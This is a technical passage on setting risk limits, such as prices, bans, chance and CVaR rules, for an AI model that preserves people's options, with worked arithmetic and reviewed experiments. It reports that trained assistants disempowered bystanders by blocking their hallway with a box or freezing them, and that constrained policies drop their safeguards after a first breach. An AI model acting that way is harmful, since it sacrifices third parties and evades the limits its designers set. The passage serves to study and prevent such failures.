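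Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) prove in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that, for a fixed number of steps without discounting, dynamic programming can exactly optimise only the plain average and the exponential form of a total reward. Tracking the whole distribution of the total doesn't add any others. The exponential form works because 2^(−k(x+y)) = 2^(−kx) · 2^(−ky). The bits a person has already had multiply the exponential term for every future plan by the same number, so they don't affect which plan is best. CVaR lacks this property.

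This is a good technical reason to price risk exponentially, but it concerns the total bits in an episode. In a total, a morning with many options can make up for an afternoon with none. Heitzig and Potham add up charges instead of bits, which limits such compensation. They get a simple recursion only at ρ = 1.

### A price forbids nothing

When k is finite, the penalty for a collapse is also finite. If the assistant also has a task, such as moving furniture, a high enough task value can therefore outweigh a collapse, as it can under any weighted bonus.

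The assistant that Heitzig and Potham propose doesn't rule out any action, even when it has no task. It chooses at random, with odds that favour actions leading to higher L, because maximising their measure could do harm if the measure misses something important. In the 2025 experiment, the parameter for how strongly the robot favours such actions was 5. At that value and k = 1, an action that leaves a person with 0 bits instead of 3 has a probability of about 1 in 33,000. An assistant that faced this choice 1,000 times in an episode would take that action at least once in about 3 per cent of episodes.

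The finite charge also depends on Heitzig and Potham's requirement that every state satisfy some possible goal. A person has therefore always attained at least one goal, so I never falls below zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop this requirement, and I then goes to minus infinity when a person can't attain any goal on the list. This makes the charge in the formula for L infinite, and the average charge is also infinite, however unlikely the event. The charge therefore acts as a ban, because every policy with any such risk gets the same lowest possible score.

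### Why a ban on breaches may be impossible to obey

A deliberate ban has two advantages: the assistant has no allowance to use by giving up on the person who needs a wider passage, and a single logged breach is enough to prove that it broke the rule. But Heitzig and Potham warn that the limit they suggest, under which L must never fall over time or never fall below its starting value, may be infeasible.

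Chance alone can make L fall. Suppose a storm closes the corridor in 2 per cent of episodes whatever the assistant does. In the morning, L accounts for both possibilities, and at k = 1 the person's prospects are worth 2.81 bits. If the storm comes, they are worth nothing, and L has fallen although the assistant did nothing wrong. A forecast that averages over good and bad news falls when the bad news arrives, so L can avoid falling only if the assistant can make up for every piece of bad luck.

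An appendix to the 2026 theory contains a milder version, in which an action is permissible if the expected charge from the next state onwards is no higher than the charge for keeping today's power forever. With γ = 0.9 and ξη = 1, the charge is 1.25 for 3 bits forever and 10 for no bits forever. If every action carries a 2 per cent risk of permanent collapse and otherwise preserves 3 bits, each has an expected charge of 1.425, and the assistant has no permissible action. If one action would instead raise the person to 4 bits in the good case, its expected charge is 0.81, so it is permissible even though it carries the same risk of collapse. Because the constraint still averages over outcomes, it can forbid every action in one situation and allow collapses in another.

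A ban is always feasible if it covers only the breaches that the assistant causes. The person's options must then stay at least as good as if the assistant had done nothing, and doing nothing always meets that requirement. But the rule needs a model of what would have happened if the assistant had done nothing, and it gives the assistant no reason to help during a storm.

### Carrying the remaining budget

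Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, developed a training method for limits that must hold almost surely, which means with probability 1. They mention aircraft landings, for which a probability of 0.99 may not be enough. Each step has a safety cost l, never negative, and the discounted total over an episode must not exceed a budget d. As in Lu and Yi's method, the augmented state holds the remaining budget m. It starts at d and changes at each step by

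m ← (m − l)/γ.

Dividing by γ accounts for the discount, since the same budget covers more of the later costs. The assistant faces the ordinary task cost while m is zero or more, and an infinite cost once m is negative. This makes the limit part of the environment, so any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can train on it.

For a floor on empowerment, l could be the number of bits by which the person's empowerment falls short of 1. Suppose the furniture job takes 60 steps, the budget is 10 and there is no discounting. The assistant can stack furniture in the corridor for 10 steps, and must carry it round the outside for the other 50. Its average reward is 5, the same as under the average floor of 2.5 bits, but the corridor is never blocked for more than 10 steps in an episode. A budget of zero would ban any breach. Because the starting budget is part of the state, a designer can train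 one policy for a range of budgets and let each person choose a stricter or looser budget afterwards.

The guarantee holds only if some policy has a finite expected cost. If a storm can use up the budget whatever the assistant does, every policy has an infinite expected cost, and careful policies score no better than careless ones. In practice, Sootla and colleagues replace infinity with a large number n, and prove that the best achievable values approach those of the infinite version as n grows. A finite n solves the storm problem because policies that breach less often score better. But it also means that a large enough gain can again outweigh a breach. In the more complicated tests, a few episodes still went over budget.

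After a breach, every action receives the same penalty, n, so the designer would again have to add an instruction to restore the person's options. The method also doesn't prevent breaches during training. Sootla and colleagues concede that an almost-sure limit can be too restrictive for some applications.

### Choosing between a price and a ban

Pricing risk inside the power measure always gives the assistant some guidance, even during a storm, and counts every further loss. But it makes the assistant hard to hold accountable, because an inspector checking L needs the list of goals, the model of the person's behaviour and the values of all the constants, and no single event in the log counts as a violation. A ban on any breach is easy for the person to understand and for the inspector to enforce, but it is useless where chance alone can cause a breach.

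A designer can turn the price into a limit by putting a floor under the sure equivalent. If it must be at least v bits, then

P(X < b) ≤ 2^(−k(v − b)),

because every breach has a charge of more than 2^(−kb). At k = 10, requiring 1.67 bits guarantees that at most 1 per cent of episodes fall below 1 bit. At k = 1 the same guarantee would take 7.64 bits, more than eight rooms can provide. This is another safe approximation of the chance rule, and at least as strict as the CVaR rule, since Nemirovski and Shapiro's result makes CVaR the tightest of this kind. It also brings back the choice of a level in bits, which the price was supposed to avoid.

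The ban makes most sense for acts that the assistant can always refrain from, such as locking a door or disabling a stop button. Losses caused by weather, faults or other people need to be priced inside the power measure or covered by one of the tail rules. Some cases will fall in between. If a storm knocks over furniture that the assistant stacked safely, blocking the only way out, somebody has to decide whether the assistant caused the breach.

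## Whether the tail is counted over moments, episodes or people

In a chance or CVaR rule, 1 per cent has so far meant 100 episodes out of 10,000. It could also mean 1 per cent of moments or of people, and the same assistant can pass under one meaning and fail under another. Assistant C leaves a person with no options in 0.8 per cent of episodes, so it passes a 1 per cent chance rule when it is counted over episodes. But if each episode is a day and the days are independent, about 95 per cent of the people who live with C will have at least one such day within a year.

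A designer also has to decide when to measure empowerment. If the measurement comes too early, there may be no tail to count.

### Before the storm or after it

Suppose the person in the corridor picks one of the eight doors, and then, with a probability of 2 per cent, a storm blocks every route and leaves them in the corridor whatever they picked. Information theorists call this an erasure channel. The message arrives either intact or not at all, and the receiver can tell which. If the person picks doors with equal odds, an onlooker starts with 3 bits of uncertainty about the choice. In 98 per cent of cases the person's final position removes all of it, and in 2 per cent it removes none, so

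I = 3 − 0.02 × 3 = 0.98 × 3 = 2.94 bits.

Any other way of picking doors starts with less uncertainty and conveys less, so 2.94 bits is the capacity.

When measured in the morning, the person's empowerment under assistant A is 2.94 bits in every episode. A's earlier mean was also 2.94 bits, but it averaged good episodes and collapses. Because X is now constant at 2.94 bits, it never falls below 1 bit, and its average over the worst 1 per cent of episodes is also 2.94 bits. A failed both tail rules before, but now passes them easily and looks better than B, which always leaves 2.4 bits. A floor of 1 bit measured this way rules out the storm only if the storm's probability is above two-thirds. Goal-based power has the same weakness. Eight goals that the person can each attain with probability 0.98 are worth 2.94 bits at ζ = 2.

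The collapse appears only if the assistant measures empowerment again after the storm, from the resulting state. The person then has either 3 bits or none, so the tail rules can apply to the cases with none.

Measured empowerment also depends on how far ahead we look. A person locked in for an hour has no empowerment over a one-minute window but still has 3 bits over a one-day window, because they can go anywhere by evening. However, a one-minute window can't detect the loss of a place that takes an hour to reach. A designer who cares about both short lock-ins and distant places needs a short window and a long one, and should measure at intervals no longer than the shortest lock-in worth preventing.

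The measurement can also take too much as given. In the earlier example of two buttons and two rooms, the assistant secretly tossed a coin to decide which button led where. If the calculation uses the result of the toss, it gives the person 1 bit of empowerment, but a person who can't see the coin has no control. The measurement should therefore take as given only what the person can find out about what has happened by the time they act, and treat everything else as random.

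### A small risk at every step

Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, distinguish a limit on the next step, given the present state, from a limit on the whole path. The two can be far apart. If each of 1,000 independent steps carries a 0.1 per cent risk of a breach, the probability of at least one breach is

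1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

To keep the probability of falling below the floor at any point on the path within 1 per cent, a designer can again use Boole's inequality and limit the sum of the probabilities at each step to 1 per cent. Divided equally among 1,000 steps, this allows 0.001 per cent per step. The limit is stricter than necessary when collapses are long, but only slightly so when the steps are independent, because the probability for the whole path is then 0.995 per cent.

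The shares needn't be equal. If only the ten steps in which furniture passes through the doorway are risky, each of those can have 0.1 per cent and the rest nothing. Cordiano and colleagues mention methods that reallocate risk across steps in this way to reduce the waste.

Counting moments also hides how breaches cluster. For example, over episodes of 1,000 steps, one assistant might leave the person with no options for the whole of one episode in a hundred and with 3 bits of empowerment in all the others. Another might remove every option with a probability of 1 per cent at each step, independently, and restore them at the next step.

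| Measure | One episode in 100 lost entirely | Each step lost with 1% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Share of moments below 1 bit | 1% | 1% |
| Average over the worst 1% at each step | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Share of episodes with any breach | 1% | over 99.9% |
| Episode averages, over the worst 1% of episodes | 0 bits | about 2.94 bits |

The second row follows a definition from Xia, Yu and Glynn (2023), in *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes*. They take the CVaR of the reward at each step, over everything that might have happened by then, and average these values over an endless run. They study risk-seeking decision-makers, who maximise the upper tail, but the definition also works for the lower tail. This measure can't distinguish the two assistants, because they have the same odds at any given step.

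The last two rows do separate the two assistants, but in opposite directions. The assistant with scattered losses fails a rule that counts any breach, while the one that takes everything from a few people fails a tail limit on the episode's average. The choice between scoring an episode by its average and by its lowest point depends on whether a brief loss can do lasting damage. If a step is a minute, most of us would rather lose ten scattered minutes than risk losing the whole stretch of nearly seventeen hours, which favours the average. But if the building is on fire during one of those minutes, the lowest point is the right score.

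### When the run never ends

If each step carries a 0.1 per cent risk of a breach, a 1 per cent limit is used up in about ten steps. The probability of a breach passes one half at step 693 and approaches certainty as the run continues. If every policy's risk per step stays above some fixed positive level, every policy eventually breaches, and none can meet a limit below 100 per cent.

Cordiano and colleagues ask when an endless run can still satisfy a chance constraint. They keep the record of whether a breach has occurred and add a marker, ψ, that equals 1 only at the step of the first breach. There can be only one first breach, so

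E[ψ₀ + ψ₁ + ψ₂ + …] = P(a breach ever occurs).

The constraint is again a sum with one term per step, and the problem is a CMDP with an augmented state. Another added variable tracks the discount, because the reward is discounted but the breach probability isn't.

The limit can be met only if the chance of a first breach falls fast enough at each step for the sum of these chances to stay within the allowance. If every unbroken run has a steady 0.1 per cent risk of breach at each step, the chance of a first breach falls as fewer runs remain unbroken, but the chances still add up to 1. If the chance of a first breach starts at 0.5 per cent and halves at each step, the sum never exceeds 1 per cent. Cordiano and colleagues prove that the sum can stay within the allowance even when disturbances have no maximum size, for instance if the system settles down and its deviations shrink geometrically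 on average. The weather doesn't behave like this, but a furniture job that is nearly finished might.

The danger in their test case is also temporary. A simulated vehicle has to reach a goal while hitting an obstacle in at most 10 per cent of runs. The goal is 3 units from the obstacle, and one step, including noise, can bring the vehicle at most 1.1 units closer to the obstacle, so a vehicle that stays near the goal is safe.

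The method adjusts a penalty λ on the first breach, raising it while the risk is above the limit. If no policy can meet the limit from a given starting point, λ grows without bound, which warns the designer. Cordiano and colleagues claim that the method converges to a deterministic policy that meets the limit, whereas Schmid and colleagues' method sometimes has to choose between two policies at random. However, the proof assumes that the breach probabilities of successive policies converge. If two policies tie at the final penalty, one within the limit and one over it, the algorithm could keep switching between them.

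As in short episodes, the best policy ignores the constraint after the first breach. In an endless run, a person who lost their options for one minute would then be unprotected for the rest of their life.

One alternative is to renew the allowance, say every year, and reset the record at the same time. This limit can be met wherever the risk in a year is small enough, and an early breach ends the protection only until the next reset. But the risk still accumulates over the years, so at 1 per cent a year, about 39 per cent of people would have at least one breach within fifty years.

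Another option is to limit the tail of the long-run average. In *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018) study this for endless runs and show that linear programming solves the problem in polynomial time when there is a single quantity to limit. Suppose each step carries a 0.1 per cent risk of a lock-in and the assistant always undoes it after ten steps. A breach is then certain, but the person spends only about 1 per cent of their time without options, and the long-run average is 2.97 bits in practically every run. A floor on the worst 1 per cent of runs can therefore be met. If 2 per cent of runs instead end in a lock-in that nobody can undo, the average over the worst 1 per cent is zero. This limit separates permanent losses from temporary ones, but it ignores any temporary loss, however long.

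### A limit set in the morning and again at noon

When a tail limit covers a whole episode, which action it favours depends on when the choice is evaluated. Suppose a storm comes at noon on 0.6 per cent of days, and the person has 3 bits of empowerment on all other days. In the storm, the assistant can either clear a side passage, which leaves the person with 1 bit for certain, or force the main doors, which has a 60 per cent chance of restoring all 3 bits and otherwise leaves the person with none.

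When the tail is calculated in the morning, all storm days can fall within the worst 1 per cent. Clearing the side passage then gives a tail average of 1.8 bits, and forcing the main doors gives 2.28 because its average outcome is higher. A floor of 2 bits set in the morning would therefore require the assistant to force the doors. At noon the storm is certain, and the tail covers only the worst 1 per cent of what may follow. Forcing the doors now scores zero and clearing the passage scores 1, so an assistant that recalculates at noon would abandon its morning plan to force the doors.

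This is time inconsistency, which *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) names as a main reason why CVaR is hard to optimise over many steps. The reverse can also happen. In the earlier example, two policies each satisfied a 1-bit CVaR limit, but choosing between them by coin toss failed it. If the choice depends on the weather instead, the assistant passes a new limit set at noon in either kind of weather but fails the limit set in the morning.

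A defender of the morning limit can say that it is the limit the person agreed to, and that judging each storm separately gives rare storms far more weight than the agreement gave them. This reply is reasonable if the person faces many days and can recover from a bad one. It is much weaker if a lock-in is permanent, because someone who has lost the gamble can't benefit from the good days that justified it.

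### Carrying the tail level forward

To keep to the morning limit, an assistant needs a record, such as the score so far, including how low the person's empowerment has fallen. Chow and colleagues, whose paper interprets CVaR as protection against model errors, instead store the tail level, which starts at 1 per cent. Their imaginary adversary can make the storm 100 times as likely, which multiplies the level by 100. In the storm the level can therefore reach 100 per cent, and the assistant then considers the average of everything that may follow. On calm days, which the adversary has made less likely, the level falls to 0.4 per cent.

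The tail level is always between 0 and 1, so tracking it takes less computation than tracking an unbounded running score, and the method became popular. But Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) found in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the method can give wrong answers, however finely one divides the tail levels. Their counterexample uses rewards, but it fits the corridor after rescaling.

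In half of the episodes the person starts in the kitchen with 1.2 bits. In the other half they start in the corridor, where the assistant chooses between 1 bit for certain and the same gamble as before, a 60 per cent chance of 3 bits and a 40 per cent chance of none. The tail level is 50 per cent. If the assistant takes the certain bit, the worst half of episodes averages 1 bit. If it gambles, 20 per cent of all episodes have zero bits and another 30 per cent in the worst half have 1.2, so the worst half averages 0.72. The best possible value is therefore 1 bit, but the method gives 1.08.

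The error comes from reversing the order of the moves. In reality the assistant chooses one action for the corridor, and the adversary then picks the odds of starting there that give that action its lowest score. If the assistant chose the gamble, the adversary would start 40 per cent of episodes in the corridor, and if it chose the certain bit, the adversary would start all of them there. The method makes the adversary pick the odds first and lets the assistant respond with whichever action scores higher at those odds. The adversary's best choice is then to start 60 per cent of episodes in the corridor, where both actions score 1.08 bits.

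Godbout and Durand prove that the reported value is never below the true one, so any error is an overestimate. Overestimates are dangerous for a floor, because a designer who asked for 1.05 bits would get a figure that appears to meet the floor even though no policy reaches it. They also examine a three-action version of the example, in which the method returns a policy worse than the best one available.

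The flaw affects the choice of a policy. For a policy that doesn't itself depend on the stored tail level, the calculation is correct, and so is Chow and colleagues' result about modelling errors. According to Hau and colleagues, methods that store the running score are also unaffected. They prove that a corrected version of the tail-level method works for value-at-risk, so the chance rule has a sound method of this kind, while CVaR does not. The difference arises because the value-at-risk formula contains a maximum where CVaR's has a minimum, and two maximisations can be swapped without changing the answer.

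Godbout and Durand show that a single trained policy that stores the tail level cannot, in general, serve every starting level, which had seemed to be one attraction of storing it. In their example, people who start at 25, 50 and 75 per cent all arrive in the same state with a stored level of 50 per cent, but each needs a different action. They recommend a separate policy for each tail level offered, whereas the method of Sootla and colleagues can serve a range of budgets with one policy.

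### Taking the tail average at every step

Nested CVaR removes the inconsistency by construction. The assistant starts at the end of the episode and takes the tail average over the possible outcomes of the last step. It then takes the tail average of those values over the possible outcomes of the step before, and so on back to the beginning. A plan worth at least 1 bit at noon in every kind of weather is therefore worth at least 1 bit in the morning.

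Chow and colleagues consider such nested measures very conservative, because they allow for the worst at every step. Suppose a person loses their last option only if the doors jam and the telephone then fails, each with a 1 per cent chance. This happens on one day in 10,000, and the tail average over whole days is 2.97 bits. The nested calculation treats first the jam and then the telephone failure as certain, so it gives zero.

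However, nested CVaR is sometimes the more lenient rule. If each of ten steps carries a 0.1 per cent risk of permanent lock-in, nearly 1 per cent of episodes end in one, and the tail average over whole episodes is only 0.01 bits. The nested calculation raises the risk at each step from 0.1 to 10 per cent, which leaves the person free with probability 0.9¹⁰ and gives 1.05 bits. Nested CVaR exaggerates the risk from misfortunes that have to occur together and can understate the total risk from many small ones that add up. A limit on whole episodes, with a separate ban on lock-ins that the assistant could avoid at the time, seems easier to defend than a nested limit.

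### The same ten people

The same questions arise when the cases are people. Suppose an assistant serves 1,000 people and, over the long run, they have no options on 1 per cent of their days, counted together. Those days could be distributed among the people in at least three ways.

| Pattern | Share of all days without options | Highest daily risk for any one person | Most people affected at once |
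|---|---|---|---|
| Each person at independent 1% risk every day | 1% | 1% | usually about 10 |
| The same ten people every day | 1% | 100% | 10 |
| Everybody, on one day in 100 | 1% | 1% | 1,000 |

A limit on the share of all days that are bad can't distinguish these patterns. Even in the second pattern, each of the 1,000 people has the same 1 per cent chance of a bad day before they know who they are. Treating a person's identity as random repeats the mistake of measuring before the storm, because the outcome isn't random for the ten people concerned. A limit on each person's risk rules out the second pattern but allows the third, in which nobody is left to open a neighbour's door. A designer might therefore also limit how many people can be without options at once.

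In *Measurized Markov Decision Processes*, Adelman and Olivares-Nadal (2024) offer a way to write such limits down. They replace the state of the world with the probability distribution over states, which changes predictably from one step to the next, and can then limit its variance or CVaR at every step. If one reads the distribution as a crowd, it gives the share of people who have no options today but not who they are, so the first two patterns look alike. A storm that hits everybody makes the distribution itself random, and Adelman and Olivares-Nadal show that their model can include such shocks.

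### When the loss falls on the bystander

In experiments with more than one person, the loss hasn't been spread randomly among them. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds with an assistant, a user it is supposed to help and a bystander. Both people earn a reward for reaching their goals. In the main examples, they share a goal square with room for both, so they have no reason to compete. The assistant doesn't know the goals and learns only to increase the user's options.

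Yang and colleagues tried four measures of those options: an estimate of effective empowerment for a user who moves at random, the spread of the user's final positions, the entropy of those positions, and the number of places within reach. They also tried four kinds of assistant. One could push and pull adjacent boxes, one could only push them, one had no body and could move any box, and one could also freeze the bystander for four steps.

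The bystander lost empowerment in all four examples and under all four measures. In the first example, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box into the hallway that the bystander needed, although stepping aside would have helped the user just as much. It never pulled the box back. The assistant that could freeze the bystander did so more often as training went on.

Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the first world by moving the key and the goals. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. The four exceptions all had a goal in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't use the box to block it.

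These figures are weak evidence about the size of a tail. The share of 106 in 110 comes from layouts with the same walls and the same bottleneck, which Yang and colleagues designed by hand, and the user starts trapped in a corner, so it doesn't measure the probability that a bystander in a real building loses their options. The results are also averages over training runs, so they don't show how often empowerment falls below a floor or how far. They do show that a floor for the user alone would leave the other person in the room unprotected, and that the loss can fall on the same person every time.

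As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained the assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 problem layouts, the bystander then gained empowerment in 52 per cent and showed no significant change in the rest. The bystander's reward rose and the user's fell. This worked better than the researchers had expected, but maximising the sum is equivalent to maximising the average over people. An outcome with 3 bits for the user and none for the bystander counts the same as one with 1.5 bits each. Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids this by giving extra weight to the people with least power. A separate floor for each person would also avoid it, but Yang and colleagues didn't test one.

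### One conversation in a thousand

*Who's in Charge?* examines 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for the risk of leading people to a distorted view of reality, to value judgements that aren't authentically theirs, or to actions at odds with their own values. It finds severe forms of these risks in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The rates are substantially higher when people discuss personal matters such as relationships and lifestyle. The study doesn't measure empowerment in bits.

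This figure of less than 0.1 per cent is a share of conversations, not the probability that a person ever has a severe case. If the risk were exactly 0.1 per cent in each conversation and independent between them, a person who had 1,000 conversations would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one severe case, by the same arithmetic as for 1,000 steps. If the cases cluster in certain people, far fewer people have any, but those who do have many. The higher rates in personal conversations suggest some clustering, because some people ask for personal advice more often than others, but a rate per conversation doesn't show how much.

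The study also measures the potential for harm rather than harm itself, and doesn't compare a person's options before and after. Some of its cases come closer to a real loss, such as those where people appear to have sent personal messages exactly as the assistant wrote them. The potential for disempowerment became more common over time, so a rate from last year may understate this year's. Conversations with more potential for disempowerment also received higher approval ratings, so a designer setting a limit can't count on the people in the tail to complain.

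### A limit for each person

If losses can concentrate on the same people, the natural response is to give each person their own limit. This is simple when each person has their own assistant at home. When several people share a building and an assistant, the calculation grows quickly. A chance rule needs a separate yes-or-no breach record for each person, so tracking ten people multiplies the number of states by 1,024.

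CVaR limits are no easier to handle, since Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove that meeting them on several quantities at once is NP-hard in general, even without any other constraint. Setting a CVaR limit for each person is a problem of this kind if each person's long-run empowerment is one of the quantities. The result concerns the worst case, so the computation may be manageable for a household of four, though it might be difficult for a hospital.

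A limit per person can also be impossible to meet. In the earlier example, one person in 200 needed a wider passage, and an assistant under a 1 per cent rule saved effort by letting that person's control collapse every time. This would breach a limit per person, because that person's risk is 100 per cent, even though the average across the population is half of one per cent. But if the building is too narrow for anyone to keep that person's way out clear on 99 days in 100, no policy meets the limit. The designer then has to leave the furniture where it is or ask that person to accept a higher risk. A limit on the whole population would have let the job go ahead without anyone asking them.

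## How much help a stricter floor costs

Leaving the furniture alone keeps everyone's way out clear but helps nobody. Most floors reduce help by less than that, and the reduction depends on what the assistant has to do to prevent a collapse in empowerment. Suppose it earns 4 units of reward by carrying furniture in the usual way, but in 2 per cent of episodes a piece falls and jams the only exit, which leaves the person with 0 bits of empowerment instead of 3. Strapping the load down lowers the risk to 0.5 per cent, but it takes time and so lowers the reward to 3.

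An average floor of 2.5 bits doesn't require straps, since the average without them is 2.94 bits. A chance rule that allows 1 per cent of episodes to fall below 1 bit requires straps in two-thirds of episodes, for an average reward of 3.33. A CVaR limit of 1 bit on the worst 1 per cent allows only 0.67 per cent of episodes to collapse, so the assistant has to use straps in eight-ninths of all episodes, for an average reward of 3.11.

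Precautions reduce the average reward substantially because they lower it in ordinary episodes too. The assistant loses far less by giving up rare breaches that it would commit to gain reward. If blocking the exit on purpose raised the reward from 4 to 10, cutting such episodes from 1 to 0.67 per cent would lower the average reward by only 0.02 units.

Reported losses are much larger in experiments with learning algorithms. These experiments limit ordinary measures of risk, such as time spent in a hazardous area, so lower figures are safer.

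### Average limits that the algorithms missed

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard algorithms that limit average cost: three Lagrangian methods, which adjust a penalty on cost during training, plus CPO and a related method, FOCOPS. A simulated robot had to reach goals or press buttons among hazards. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, each violation added 1 to the cost, and the budget was 25 per episode. Tetteh and Fleming ran every finished policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and averaged the costs of the ten most costly. The figures below are averages over one to four training runs.

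| Task | Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Average cost of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
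| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The average cost in the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. But eight of the nine rows also exceed the budget on average across all episodes, so the paper's title fits only CPO on PointGoal1, which earned about a ninth of the best return. The other eight are evidence that these algorithms often fail to enforce an average limit, but they provide little evidence about the tail when an average limit holds. Hou and colleagues found that 18 of 175 policies met the budget on average but exceeded it in the tail. This combination does occur, but it was not the usual outcome in either study.

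### Losing the return without gaining safety

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter approaches on PointGoal1, two of them also on PointButton1, in 38 training runs.

- **Feasibility gating** predicts where the robot can still avoid a violation. It pursues reward there and only tries to reduce violations elsewhere.
- **Budget as state** follows Sauté RL, with a penalty in place of the reward once the robot has overspent its budget.
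- **A tail-driven penalty** rises or falls with the tail of the costs in the ten most recent training episodes.
- **A quantile critic** predicts the whole distribution of later cost for each state and action, and penalises actions with a bad upper tail.

For all four, return fell towards zero as the penalties grew, while the average cost of the worst tenth on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, that average stayed between 200 and 420.

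This loss of return looks extreme, but the tail limit alone can't explain all of it. The hazards in PointGoal1 don't move, so a robot that starts clear of them and stands still incurs no cost. A designer could run the SAC-Lagrangian robot in a randomly chosen one in twenty episodes and keep it still in the rest. Half of the worst tenth of episodes would then cost 48 on average and the other half nothing, for a tail average of 24 and an overall return of about 1.3. This policy would be nearly useless, but it would stay within the limit and earn some return, and none of the trained policies did both. The best return possible under the limit therefore lies between 1.3 and the 25 or so that the unsafe policies earned, and the experiments don't narrow that range. Tetteh and Fleming concede that they haven't isolated the cause, and suggest that the hazards may lie where the task requires the robot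 to go.

### Where a strict limit was affordable

Tail limits worked much better on four tasks in which a simulated body earns reward by running forward and incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming's method, OQ-SAC, penalises the upper tail of predicted cost and explores actions that appear to offer high reward and low cost. It met the tail limit in every training run on three of the tasks. On the fourth, it met the limit in four of five runs, and the other run had a tail average of 28.3.

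On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, OQ-SAC earned 2,868 without any violations. SAC-Lagrangian earned 3,255, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged a cost of 597. Giving up 12 per cent of the return to eliminate violations seems worthwhile, although SAC-Lagrangian's returns varied so much between its three runs that the percentage is very rough. On Hopper, a one-legged runner, OQ-SAC's return was 25 per cent lower than SAC-Lagrangian's, and its tail average was 1 instead of 97. SAC-Lagrangian also met the tail limit, in a single run on each task, when Tetteh and Fleming trained it to a lower average cost than the budget, so a special algorithm wasn't essential.

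They attribute the contrast to how often an episode both stays within budget and earns a high return. All 200 HalfCheetah episodes they examined were within budget, with a median return of 2,931. On PointGoal2, the episodes within budget earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, some of them earned a great deal, but only 7 per cent of episodes were within budget. The HalfCheetah runner can still run if it slows down a little, but the PointButton1 robot may have no clear path to the button.

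Results from PointGoal1 with different numbers of hazards give some support to this account. With one, four and eight hazards, OQ-SAC's return stayed near 27, but the share of episodes within budget fell from 90 to 62 to 34 per cent, and the tail average rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With sixteen, the return dropped to 6.8 and the tail average reached 397. The run with two hazards didn't fit the pattern. Its return was slightly negative, and its tail average was 116 even though 94 per cent of episodes were within budget. The six unsafe episodes must have had an average cost of at least 177, so the share of safe episodes isn't enough to predict the tail average. Each setting had only one training run, and none met the limit.

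Hou and colleagues found nearly the opposite contrast between driving and running. On a navigation task, a method that gives extra weight to costly episodes earned 17.1, against 18.8 for PPO-Lagrangian, and cut the tail cost per step from 2.01 to 0.05. On Hopper, the same method earned 607, against PPO-Lagrangian's 3,498. They had replaced the usual costs with an artificial one, a small penalty for large actions plus a spike when the robot's observations became extreme. So how much reward a strict limit sacrifices seems to depend on whether the costly states lie on the way to the reward, which can change with the definition of cost. Another tail-aware method avoided most of the loss on Hopper, earning 3,129 with a tail cost of 0.016, about a sixth of PPO-Lagrangian's. These tail figures are rough, since each is the worst of 20 test episodes, averaged over five training runs.

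### A bound from the mean and the spread

A designer can make a tail limit easier to learn by replacing it with a stricter one. Cantelli's inequality limits the probability of a low score using only the mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a floor b below the mean,

P(X ≤ b) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (μ − b)²).

The proof uses any number u ≥ 0. Whenever X ≤ b, (μ − X + u)² is at least (μ − b + u)². The average of (μ − X + u)² over all episodes is σ² + u², so the share of episodes with X ≤ b is at most (σ² + u²)/(μ − b + u)². Choosing u = σ²/(μ − b) minimizes this bound and gives the formula.

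Assistant C leaves the person with 3 bits in 99.2 per cent of episodes and none in 0.8 per cent, so μ is 2.976 and σ² is 0.0714. With a floor of 1 bit, the bound is 1.8 per cent, more than twice the true 0.8 per cent. A designer who requires the bound to be at most 1 per cent therefore rejects C, even though the chance rule accepts it.

Requiring the bound to be at most α is the same as requiring

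μ − σ√((1 − α)/α) ≥ b,

the condition that the chance and CVaR rules reduce to when a designer knows only the mean and standard deviation. The left-hand side is the lowest CVaR that any distribution with this mean and standard deviation can have. The actual distribution is one of them, so its CVaR is at least as high. The acceptable policies are thus nested: every policy that meets the Cantelli condition also meets the CVaR rule, and every policy that meets the CVaR rule also meets the chance rule.

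If ordinary episodes are worth 3 bits and every breach is a complete collapse, the chance rule allows 100 collapses in 10,000 episodes, the CVaR rule about 67, and the Cantelli condition about 44. In the furniture example, strapping down every load still leaves 50 collapses. The assistant can meet the chance and CVaR rules without strapping down every load. To meet the Cantelli condition, it has to strap down every load and also leave the furniture where it is in about one episode in nine, which lowers its average reward to 2.67.

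### What the stricter bound cost in tests

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, by Rohan Tangri and Jan-Peter Calliess, uses this inequality in a training method called Canary. Canary extends CPO by keeping a running total of cost in the state, which lets it estimate the spread of costs as well as their average. Tangri and Calliess compared it with CPO trained on a yes/no record of breaches (the indicator method) and with two methods that limit CVaR, CPPO and CVaR-CPO. They allowed at most 2 per cent of episodes to exceed a cost limit.

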